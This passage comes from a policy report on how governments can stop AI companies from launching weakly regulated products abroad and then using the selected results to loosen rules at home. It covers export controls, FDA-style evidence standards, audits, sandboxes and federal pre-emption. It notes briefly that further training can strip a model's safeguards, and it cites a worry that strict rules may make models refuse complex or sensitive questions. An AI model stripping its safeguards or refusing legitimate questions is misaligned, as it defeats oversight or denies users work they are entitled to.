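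Ansari also found that the controls are ready only if the organization running the model cooperates and its users are not too capable. None would be adequate against a highly capable, state-backed organization. People who run a copied model on their own computers can avoid cloud companies' controls, and further training can remove safeguards inside the model.

These controls would therefore probably be much weaker abroad. If the hypothetical company rented computers in the host country from a cloud provider based in its home country, the home government could still give that provider orders. If the company used the host government's own data center, the controls would work only with the host government's help. Ansari notes that an international agreement could create shared certification bodies, which no country can do alone.

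### China's draft export controls

A home government can also try to block the export of a model. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that, until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

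If the invented company were Chinese and its model were on the list, it would have to deal with its own government before installing the model on servers in the host country. The Chinese government could then block the launch before the company had any foreign results to publicize.

But the draft does not cover access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The company could keep the model on servers in China, offer it to the same foreign customers over the internet, and collect the same satisfaction scores and success stories. The draft would therefore do little to stop the two-step route for an online service. It also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers.

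These exceptions make more sense if the main aim is to keep control of Chinese technology. The commerce ministry said that one aim was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. The US government's June 2026 order against Anthropic was much broader in one respect, because it stopped foreigners from using two models as well as from acquiring them.

### Enforcement, retaliation and conflicting laws

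Even a law that clearly covers foreign conduct may be hard to enforce. Officials have to discover what happened, and a company with no staff or property in their country can ignore a fine. The EU AI Act partly addresses this through authorized representatives in the EU, whom regulators can contact when a company is based elsewhere.

A company may also be unable to obey both countries' laws. Suppose the host country treats the results of a safety test as a state secret, while California requires the company to publish a summary of them. SB 53 lets a developer remove information to comply with federal or state law, but it does not mention foreign law. The developer could try to rely on the exceptions for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or American national security. If none applied, it would have to break one country's law or stay out of the host country.

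Other governments may retaliate if a country punishes their companies for what they do outside its borders. Europe is especially exposed because it relies on American models, and the June order showed how quickly the US government can cut off access to them.

The host country can also object to foreign rules on principle. Its citizens had no vote on them, and a country with few doctors might reasonably welcome a medical AI that a richer country rejects. This objection is persuasive when the harm stays with people who live under the host's laws. It is much weaker for a model that could help someone start an epidemic, because the harm could spread to other countries.

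Nussbaum doubts that any of these efforts will work very well. Money launderers spread companies and accounts over many countries, so no single government can see the whole arrangement. AI companies could do the same, because data crosses borders as easily as money and some governments will compete for the business. Shipowners often register their ships in Panama or Liberia to avoid stricter rules, even though ships are large and easy to track. American states compete for business too, as Delaware does for company registrations.

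Nussbaum expects enforcement to depend partly on large technology companies, which would have to check for abuse as banks do, and partly on journalists and whistleblowers. SB 53 already protects some whistleblowers, so a Californian employee responsible for managing critical safety incidents could report that a model posed a catastrophic danger even if the company had released it only abroad. According to Kwon and Casper, New York's act has no such protection.

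The comparison with money laundering fits someone who secretly runs a copied model to commit fraud. It fits the two-step route less well, because a company that wants to change the law at home has to publicize what it did abroad. The company also wants to sell its product at home eventually, so the home government could allow sales only if the company met certain safety duties during its foreign launch.

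Shipping is a precedent for this. A ship registered in Panama still has to enter other countries' ports, where inspectors can detain it if it is unsafe. The hypothetical company would face a similar inspection in July 2028. A company that never planned to sell at home could ignore the threat, as could anyone who had copied its weights.

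## How rules can be changed without rewarding selective evidence

A government that controls access to its market can decide in advance which foreign results will count when a company asks it to change a rule. Companies have a reason to publicize their successes and hide their failures if officials accept any favorable result from abroad, but if officials ignore all foreign results, people at home may wait years for a product that already works elsewhere.

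A company can find grateful patients even for a useless treatment, so officials need a full count of the results. In a 2008 study, Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who once reviewed drugs for the FDA, and his colleagues compared 74 antidepressant trials in the agency's files with the versions in medical journals. The FDA had judged 51 percent of the trials positive, but someone who read only the journals would have thought that 94 percent were. The agency had the more accurate picture because companies had to register their trials with it, including the ones that failed.

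### The FDA's rule on foreign trials

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Foreign data* (2006) allows the FDA to approve a drug based only on foreign trials if the trials meet US criteria and the results apply to Americans and US medical practice. The investigators must also have "recognized competence". Finally, the FDA must be able to trust the data without visiting the site or, if it thinks a visit is necessary, validate the data by inspection or other means.

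CustomsMobile's *Research conducted outside the United States* shows that the same tests apply to medical devices that need the FDA's strictest form of approval, a category that can include AI software. Foreign data that fail the tests may still support an application that also has American evidence.

The inspection test does the most to stop a company from choosing its own evidence, but the FDA has often had little capacity to use it. Critics worried that local regulators in developing countries could not ensure honest data. The inspector general of HHS, the federal health department, found that for drugs and biological products approved in fiscal 2008, the FDA had inspected 0.7 percent of foreign trial sites and 1.9 percent of American ones. If ten foreign sites had invented their results and inspectors had chosen sites at random at that rate, they would have had about a 7 percent chance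 of visiting at least one of them.

FDA leaders have since taken a firmer position. They warned that the agency may reject foreign data if its inspectors cannot get adequate access, and said that "sponsors and clinical investigators must open their doors to the FDA", according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Reaffirms GCP Standards Amid Growing Concerns Over Foreign Clinical Trial Data*.

This rule governs the approval of one product under existing law, while a company on the two-step route wants to change the law itself. A legislature can amend a statute for any reason, so no evidence standard can bind it. But the agencies in California, New York and Illinois that will recommend changes to their states' AI laws could adopt a standard before they write their first reports. Legislators could still ignore the standard, but they would have to do so openly.

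### An AI version of the rule

AI products change faster than drugs, and the developer usually holds nearly all the records. An AI version of the FDA's rule would therefore need to specify in more detail what the company must count and who can check the count.

| Condition | What the company would have to do | What this would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Registration before launch | Tell the home regulator where it will launch, what it will measure and for how long | Publicizing only the country where things went best |
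| Complete counts | Report all users and all known incidents, including people who stopped using the product | Presenting testimonials as results |
| Same model version | Identify the model and safeguards behind each result | Using an old model's record to sell a new one |
| Access to logs | Let the regulator or an independent auditor choose which records to examine | Leaving out failures |
| Separate proof for tail risks | Submit safety tests, near misses and evidence that safeguards would limit the damage | Treating a clean record as proof against rare disasters |

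Medical research offers some evidence that registration works. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main measure in advance, only two did. Treatments had also improved by then, which made further gains harder to find, but that may not explain all of such a large drop.

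The home regulator could require registration without any power over the foreign launch, by giving little weight to results from a launch that the company had not registered. This would be hard on a small company that had not registered because it never expected to return home, so the regulator could let unregistered results justify a trial but not a change in the rule. Warnings of harm should not need registration, because some harms are unforeseen, as the birth defects caused by thalidomide were.

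The version requirement is harder to apply, because developers may replace a model before anyone has finished studying it. The FDA partly solves this for AI medical devices by letting manufacturers describe planned changes, and how they will test them, in advance. An AI company could similarly run its new model on the old model's cases. That works well for photographs but less well for conversations, since patients might have answered a new model's questions differently.

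Checking logs raises the problem of who chooses the auditor. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Utah legislators are considering mandatory AI audits but worry about companies selecting and paying their own auditors. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, told the panel that lawmakers first need to define what an audit would measure.

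An experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat supports the worry about how auditors are paid. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a common fund and had others recheck their work. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Illinois could try something similar when its annual AI audits begin in 2028, although far fewer people can audit a frontier model than can measure factory pollution.

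### The skin-infection service under this standard

The hypothetical company described earlier, whose AI system prescribes antibiotics for skin infections without a doctor, treated 200,000 people in a neighboring country. Suppose it replaced its model after a year and now wants to sell the new version at home. Only 80,000 of those patients used the new version, so the other 120,000 no longer count as direct evidence about the product it wants to sell.

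The company followed up 72,000 of the 80,000 and found that 72 had gone to the hospital because their infections got worse. That is 0.1 percent, compared with 0.15 percent for similar patients who saw a doctor. The company announced that its service cuts hospital admissions by a third.

The other 8,000 patients could erase that advantage. If 48 of them went to the hospital, the total would be 120 out of 80,000, the same rate as for doctors. This is quite possible, since someone in a hospital bed may not answer a follow-up message. The regulator could choose 1,000 of the missing patients at random and look up their hospital records. If 48 of the 8,000 had gone to the hospital, the sample should include about six of them, and the chance of finding one or none would be less than 2 percent. A result that low would largely settle the question in the company's favor.

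The regulator would also have to ask whether the results apply at home. Suppose the system does worse on dark skin, where redness is harder to see:

| Patients the company followed | Number | Went to the hospital | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark skin | 3,600 | 11 | 0.31% |
| Lighter skin | 68,400 | 61 | 0.09% |

Only 5 percent of the patients abroad had dark skin, compared with 30 percent of people in the home country. With the home country's mix, the expected rate would be just over 0.15 percent, which would eliminate the whole advantage over the foreign doctors. Doctors may also do worse on dark skin, so a fair comparison would need their results for each group. Eleven cases are also too few to give a precise rate.

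A reasonable regulator might let the system prescribe alone for patients with lighter skin and have a doctor confirm the other cases while it gathers more data. That would be safer, but patients with darker skin would get slower service, and some of them would understandably object.

These counts would be little help in judging the risk that a faulty update sends thousands of people the wrong dose in one day. To address that risk, the company could show the regulator a simple program, separate from the AI model, that blocks excessive doses and stops the service if prescriptions suddenly jump. The regulator could then try to defeat it. Tracking antibiotic resistance would take several years of laboratory monitoring, perhaps with a limit on prescriptions in the meantime.

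A general-purpose model that might help someone build a biological weapon is a much harder case. Its customers' experience would be almost irrelevant to that danger, so the company would have to rely on safety tests and evidence about its safeguards.

### Safeguards on the decision itself

Good evidence does not help if the person deciding has no reason to read it. One remedy is to require several people to agree. The CFTC has five seats, but it had only one sitting member when it approved perpetual futures. Creating more seats is not enough, because they can be left empty. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, also has five seats, but President Trump removed its two Democratic members in 2025. In July 2026 the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement that could weaken state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President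 or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

A law could require a minimum number of members or votes from both parties, but this could leave the body unable to act. The Federal Election Commission has six seats and needs four votes to act, and it had fewer than four members for most of the period from September 2019 to December 2020.

Requiring officials to publish their reasons has a better record, at least where courts can review them. In 1981 the Reagan administration canceled a rule that new cars must have airbags or automatic seat belts. The Supreme Court decided in 1983 that the government had not adequately explained why it dropped the rule, including why it had not simply required airbags. The government brought back a version of the rule the next year. But the requirement to publish reasons also slows down sensible changes, because officials spend months preparing for lawsuits, and it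 does not apply to legislators.

A compulsory waiting period gives critics time to examine the company's evidence. The CFTC approved its first perpetual nearly three weeks before it asked the public how to interpret the legal definition at issue, and a waiting period would have put the public's comments before the approval. The harm from waiting depends on the product. If the skin-infection service would prevent 40 hospital admissions a year domestically, a three-month wait would mean about ten avoidable admissions.

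An expiry date helps whichever side benefits if lawmakers do nothing. The federal ban on many semi-automatic "assault weapons" lapsed in 2004 because Congress had given it a ten-year limit and did not renew it. A government that wants to resist selective evidence should therefore put the expiry date on the new permission, not on the safety rule. Renewal can still become automatic, as it nearly has for the spending restriction on mitochondrial replacement.

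Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed that AI companies operate under federal charters they would have to renew every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Ten years is a long time in AI, and a company could become what Pollman and Barry call "too big to ban" well before its first renewal.

Granting permission in stages avoids some of this, because officials can withdraw it while the product still has few users. California gives driverless cars separate permits for testing and for wider use. In October 2023 a car from Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another vehicle knocked her into its path. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging. Cruise disputed this but later admitted giving federal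 investigators a false report. The permits worked as intended, although the state might have acted sooner with direct access to the car's records.

### Treaties against lowering standards

Governments can also promise each other not to weaken their rules. The 2020 trade agreement between the European Union and Britain says that neither may reduce its labor or environmental protection below the level at the end of 2020 "in a manner affecting trade or investment". Either side can take a suspected breach to a panel of experts. A similar agreement on AI could stop a government from dropping safety tests to attract developers.

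The words about trade make such a promise hard to enforce. In 2010 the United States complained, under an agreement with similar wording, that Guatemala was failing to enforce its labor laws. Seven years later a panel found that Guatemala had failed to do so at several workplaces, but ruled against the United States because it had not proved enough of an effect on trade.

The EU did better in a case against South Korea, which concerned a promise on workers' rights that did not require proof of such an effect. A panel ruled mostly for the EU in January 2021, and Korea ratified three international labor conventions that April. Korea's government was already working toward ratification, so the ruling was probably not the only cause.

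A treaty like this would also protect bad rules, so it should let a country relax an AI rule if that country publishes evidence that meets an agreed standard. Countries would still argue about whether the evidence was good enough, but the dispute would be about safety rather than trade.

### A faster legal route at home

The opposite approach is to give companies less reason to leave. One way is a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial like those Britain offers financial firms. The EU AI Act provides for national sandboxes, in which a company that follows the agreed plan in good faith avoids administrative fines but still has to compensate people it harms.

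Utah has gone further with a product much like the invented one. In January 2026 the state announced that it was letting Doctronic, a health company, use AI to renew some existing prescriptions without a doctor's approval each time. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the system worked alone. A company with access to a program like this can collect evidence under its own regulator's supervision, so it has much less reason to deploy abroad.

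Abiri's figures for the British sandbox cover speed and investment, but not whether customers were safer. Drug regulation offers better evidence because researchers can check what happened to products after early approval. Since 1992 the FDA has given some drugs for serious diseases "accelerated approval" when they show an early sign of benefit, such as shrinking a tumor. The company must later prove that patients actually do better.

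The program has done a great deal of good. In 1996 the FDA approved the HIV drug indinavir in 42 days, and the American death rate from HIV fell by about 47 percent the following year as patients took new combinations of drugs.

The record for cancer is mixed. Kesselheim and two colleagues looked at 46 uses that the FDA had approved this way from 2013 to 2017. By 2023, confirmatory trials had shown that patients lived longer or better in only 20 of them, but the FDA had converted 29 to regular approval. Companies had withdrawn ten.

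Withdrawal can also be slow. The FDA granted accelerated approval in 2011 to Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth. A larger trial found in 2019 that it did not work, but it stayed on the market until 2023. Congress has since let the FDA require companies to start the confirmatory trial before accelerated approval, which makes it harder for them to delay an unfavorable result.

A fast route can therefore turn into the weaker rule that the company wanted. The risk is greatest when the people running the route want it to grow. In Montana, for example, an affiliate of an investment firm chose the members of the first review board. A sandbox with a user limit and a fixed end date is safer, especially if the regulator must publish the results even when they are bad. But a sandbox limited to 1,000 users would probably miss a harm that affects one person in 10,000, so a company that succeeds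 there would still need to expand in stages.

### Moving the decision to Washington

Federal pre-emption of state AI laws would change who makes the rules, and Congress could impose it without any new evidence about whether the state rules work. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts more than 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which almost 150 became law.

As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a general law overriding state AI laws. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Again Drops Bid to Block State AI Laws* reports that in 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a five-year pause on such laws from a budget bill, and that a later attempt to block them through the annual defense bill also failed. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 then created a Justice Department task force to sue states and threatened to withhold some broadband money from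 them. K&L Gates' *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026) reports that the task force started work in January but that other important parts of the plan had stalled by May.

The threats may have had some effect anyway. According to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026), the possible loss of broadband money influenced Virginia legislators' decision to hold back on AI bills. The Justice Department also joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. Colorado replaced the law in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The privacy group EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". But Colorado had already postponed the original law, so the lawsuit may only have sped up the law's replacement.

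The bills in Congress differ mainly in whether they set a floor, which lets states be stricter, or a ceiling, which does not. In its March 2026 proposal, the White House leaned toward a ceiling for developers. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the White House said states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon".

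In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the draft that combined federal safety duties with a three-year limit on state laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent verification among those duties. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads an AI safety group, told Roll Call (2026) that the draft would turn the current floor "into a federal ceiling".

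Their FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. In November Trahan proposed making it a minimum standard instead, so that stricter state laws would survive. A Senate draft from September would override state laws but also let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Any of these proposals that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will have to start again in the next Congress, where Democrats will control the House.

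A ceiling would make the two-step route easier if it replaced several rules with one weak rule. Suppose a company has a 30 percent chance of persuading each of three states to drop the same duty, and the states decide independently. Its chance of persuading all three is less than 3 percent, compared with 30 percent for a single federal agency that is equally easy to persuade. The gap would be smaller in practice because states influence one another, but a company that sells nationwide would still face the duty as long as one large state kept it.

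Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, calls the states "laboratories of democracy" and says of the proposed pause, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Differences between states could help researchers learn, for example, whether a rule on hiring software reduces discrimination. Researchers would learn much less about catastrophic risk this way, because people in Texas and Illinois mostly use the same frontier models. Fiefia accepts that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

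Schruers wants one national standard because some state rules conflict. For example, some laws make companies verify users' ages while limiting the personal information they may collect to do it. He expects compliance costs to hurt small businesses most and thinks some services may leave states where those costs are too high. This is a good argument for uniform definitions and reporting forms, but a weaker one for removing the strictest duties, because in the state frontier laws those duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

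Alan Butler, who leads EPIC, told the same panel that Congress should adopt the strongest state protections as the national standard. A strict federal law could be safer than three modest state laws, particularly if a well-staffed agency could inspect foreign data. But companies would also gain much more from weakening it than from weakening any one state law.

### Lives lost while waiting

Every safeguard described here takes time, and people can die while officials check the evidence. Suppose five medical AI products seem to work well abroad. Four would each save 200 lives a year at home, and the fifth would kill 500 people a year for two years before anyone withdrew it. A two-year review that catches the bad product prevents 1,000 deaths, but it also delays the four good ones, which would have saved 1,600 people in that time. Admitting all five at once would therefore have saved 600 more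 lives than the review.

If the review took six months and still caught the bad product, it would prevent 1,000 deaths, but 400 people would die because of the delay. A government that demands better evidence therefore has to pay for enough inspectors and statisticians to examine it quickly. It should also publish an estimate of the harm caused by each month of delay, since the people harmed seldom know that the delay affected them.

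Caution can also make a product worse without keeping it off the market. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that overly strict rules could lead AI models to refuse complex or sensitive questions, which would make them less useful to students and researchers.

This objection is strongest for products whose mistakes officials can see and reverse. For a model that might contribute to a catastrophe, the answer depends on the probability of that catastrophe, which nobody can measure well. If releasing the model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people, the expected loss would be 1,000 lives, more than were lost to the six-month review in the example. If the chance were 1 in 100,000, the expected loss would be ten lives, and the same delay would be very hard to defend.
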